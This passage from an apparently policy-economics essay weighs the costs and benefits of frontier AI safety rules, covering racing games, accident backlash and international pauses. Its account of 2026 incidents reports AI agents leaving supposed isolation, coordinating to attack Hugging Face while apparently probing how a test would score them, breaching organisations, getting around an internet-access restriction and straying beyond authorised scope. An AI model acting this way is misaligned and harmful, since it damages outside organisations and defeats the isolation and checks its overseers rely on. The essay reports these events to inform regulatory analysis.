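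- If λ > (1 − g)α, racing no matter what stops being a stable arrangement, but pacing remains one.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down, and the upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, were 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research would make restraint easier to sustain.

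In one of their examples λ is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing too. That small loss is enough to make it race, although both firms would earn more if both kept to a safe pace. A regulator could help here by making each firm confident that the other will slow down.

It is harder to be confident that pacing will last when rivals can't see each other's unreleased models. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if each firm can discover the others' progress quickly enough. Otherwise, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before the others respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could speed up this discovery. This is a better reason for outside access than the hope that an auditor will spot every dangerous ability.

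The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a disaster that would be terrible for everyone else might still leave λ below the lower cutoff, and they would then race. Voluntary restraint is therefore least reliable when the harm falls mainly on outsiders.

### How accidents slow innovation

An accident can also set back a technology by turning the public against it. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024), Makarin, Qian and Wang find that construction of new nuclear plants slowed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, particularly in democracies, and that countries burned more fossil fuel instead. They estimate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of 318 million expected years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

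The American figure is open to the same kind of objection as Peltzman's estimate for drugs. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island and years of rising construction costs. Chernobyl could not have caused that decline, though it may have made a revival less likely. The disaster also happened at a Soviet plant, which Western safety rules did not cover. A country with strict AI rules could likewise suffer a backlash after an accident in another country.

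As a rough illustration, suppose a backlash after a serious accident led to a three-year ban on new frontier models. If each month of delay cost $1 billion, the ban would cost $36 billion. If preventing bans were its only benefit, the $3 billion rule would have to cut the annual chance of such an accident by more than eight percentage points to pay for itself. This threshold would be the same if models were more valuable, because the costs of the ban and of the rule's yearly delay would rise in proportion. A $300 million rule would need a cut of less than one point. Fear of a backlash is therefore a good argument for cheap rules, but usually not for rules that cause long delays.

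One company's accident can also hurt all the others, which is why Trout treats the risk of an "AI Three Mile Island" as a collective action problem. Each developer bears the full burden of its own caution, while its rivals share the benefit to the industry's reputation.

Events in 2026 show part of this process. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Later in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating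 back to April.

Both companies then slowed some of their own work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

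These pauses were expensive if they delayed new models. At the illustrative $1 billion a month, a two-week delay costs about $460 million, or 23 times one developer's annual compliance budget. But the companies chose to pause, and a pause doesn't necessarily delay a release by its full length. The shelved model is even harder to attribute to the July attack, because its own test results were reason enough to hold it back.

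The political response was also milder than the one nuclear power faced. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and in September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. The White House accord followed, although President Trump promised on the day he signed it never to "stifle" AI. The attack did not prompt everything that happened that autumn. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft bill in June.

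The existing rules, and many of the proposed ones, probably would not have prevented the attack. California's law had been in force since January. The agents were in an internal test, so a deployment licence would not have applied to them. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would have started too late to help. A rule requiring developers to isolate such tests properly, with an outside inspection beforehand, might have worked if the inspector had found the gap that the company missed. But a law that required more tests of hacking ability without better isolation could have made accidents like this more common.

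### If rules prevent little or delay something valuable

This record supports the objection that safety rules may cost money and prevent almost nothing. How much that matters depends on what the rule costs. At the lower risk estimate of about 0.4% a year, a $300 million rule would need to prevent about one in 12 disasters costing $1 trillion each to break even, while the $3 billion rule would need to prevent four in five. Cheap reporting rules can also show whether the risk is closer to 0.4% or 60%, which would give legislators better evidence for deciding on a licence. But if a catastrophe happened before that evidence was available, starting with only reporting rules would have been the wrong choice.

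Delay can also lead to deaths. If advanced AI would eventually save a million people a year by speeding up medical research, a three-month delay would mean 250,000 more deaths. To save more lives than that, the delay would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by more than about 0.003 percentage points. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the cut would have to be more than 25 percentage points. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk from AI if it lengthens their lives than if it only makes them richer, because the benefit and the risk then both affect how long they live.

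A third worry is that rules will slow safety research too. In his paper on allocating computation, Gan considers moving computation from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, while leaving capability research unchanged. No new capability is delayed, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose services worth about two months of their average use over the 18-month period. If this is roughly right, a safety requirement need not slow frontier development, but some of the lost services would be ones that downstream firms use, including the small firms that frontier laws are meant to spare.

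Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation is itself dangerous. For example, if criminals already have a model that finds software flaws, holding back a better model that could fix those flaws would prolong the danger. This is a reason to let defenders use a new model early, which a licence could allow.

### If development moves abroad

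Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Part of the fear is that developers would leave a country with strict rules. A market-access rule largely prevents this, because it applies to anyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act works this way, so a developer that sells in the EU can't avoid it by moving from Paris to San Francisco.

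Such a rule works best in a large market. If a developer earns 3% of its $35 billion annual revenue in one country and keeps 30% of that as profit, it makes about $315 million a year there. A $20 million compliance bill would not drive it away, but a rule that forced it to delay its models worldwide might. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, observe that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape the market. Even a large market can't fully protect itself this way, because someone could still use a model never sold in Europe to attack a European hospital.

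The other fear is that foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones, will catch up while domestic developers wait. Abiri answers that AI leads are too short to be worth sacrificing safety for, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures are from early 2025 and cover general performance. The gap in dangerous skills can be much wider, as Kimi K3's results on writing software exploits showed. A short lead is also easy to lose. A three-month delay in research would halve an American developer's six-month lead, although delaying only the release may shorten it much less.

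Abiri also claims that regulation often speeds up innovation and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", though subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped those companies. Research he cites found that environmental rules can encourage cleaner technology and generally have small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that a well-designed rule need not ruin an industry, but it is weak evidence that such a rule would help frontier AI.

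His argument about security is more persuasive. A country that removes safeguards to stay ahead may make its models easier for adversaries to steal, copy or misuse, so a faster developer with poor security could supply its rival with models. This supports rules on security much better than rules on how quickly a developer may train its next model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare racing with pausing for two countries. If both race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety, it falls to 29%, and if both pause, it falls to 27%. The leader could therefore get most of the benefit by pausing alone, but in this scenario a pause of more than 12 months would let the follower overtake it.

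A joint pause could last longer. A 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the danger ends once the first country has developed advanced AI safely. If the second country's development remains just as dangerous after that, the chance is 79%, almost as high as with no pause. A joint pause would require each side to check what the other was doing. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking, according to Axios, but neither promised to slow down.
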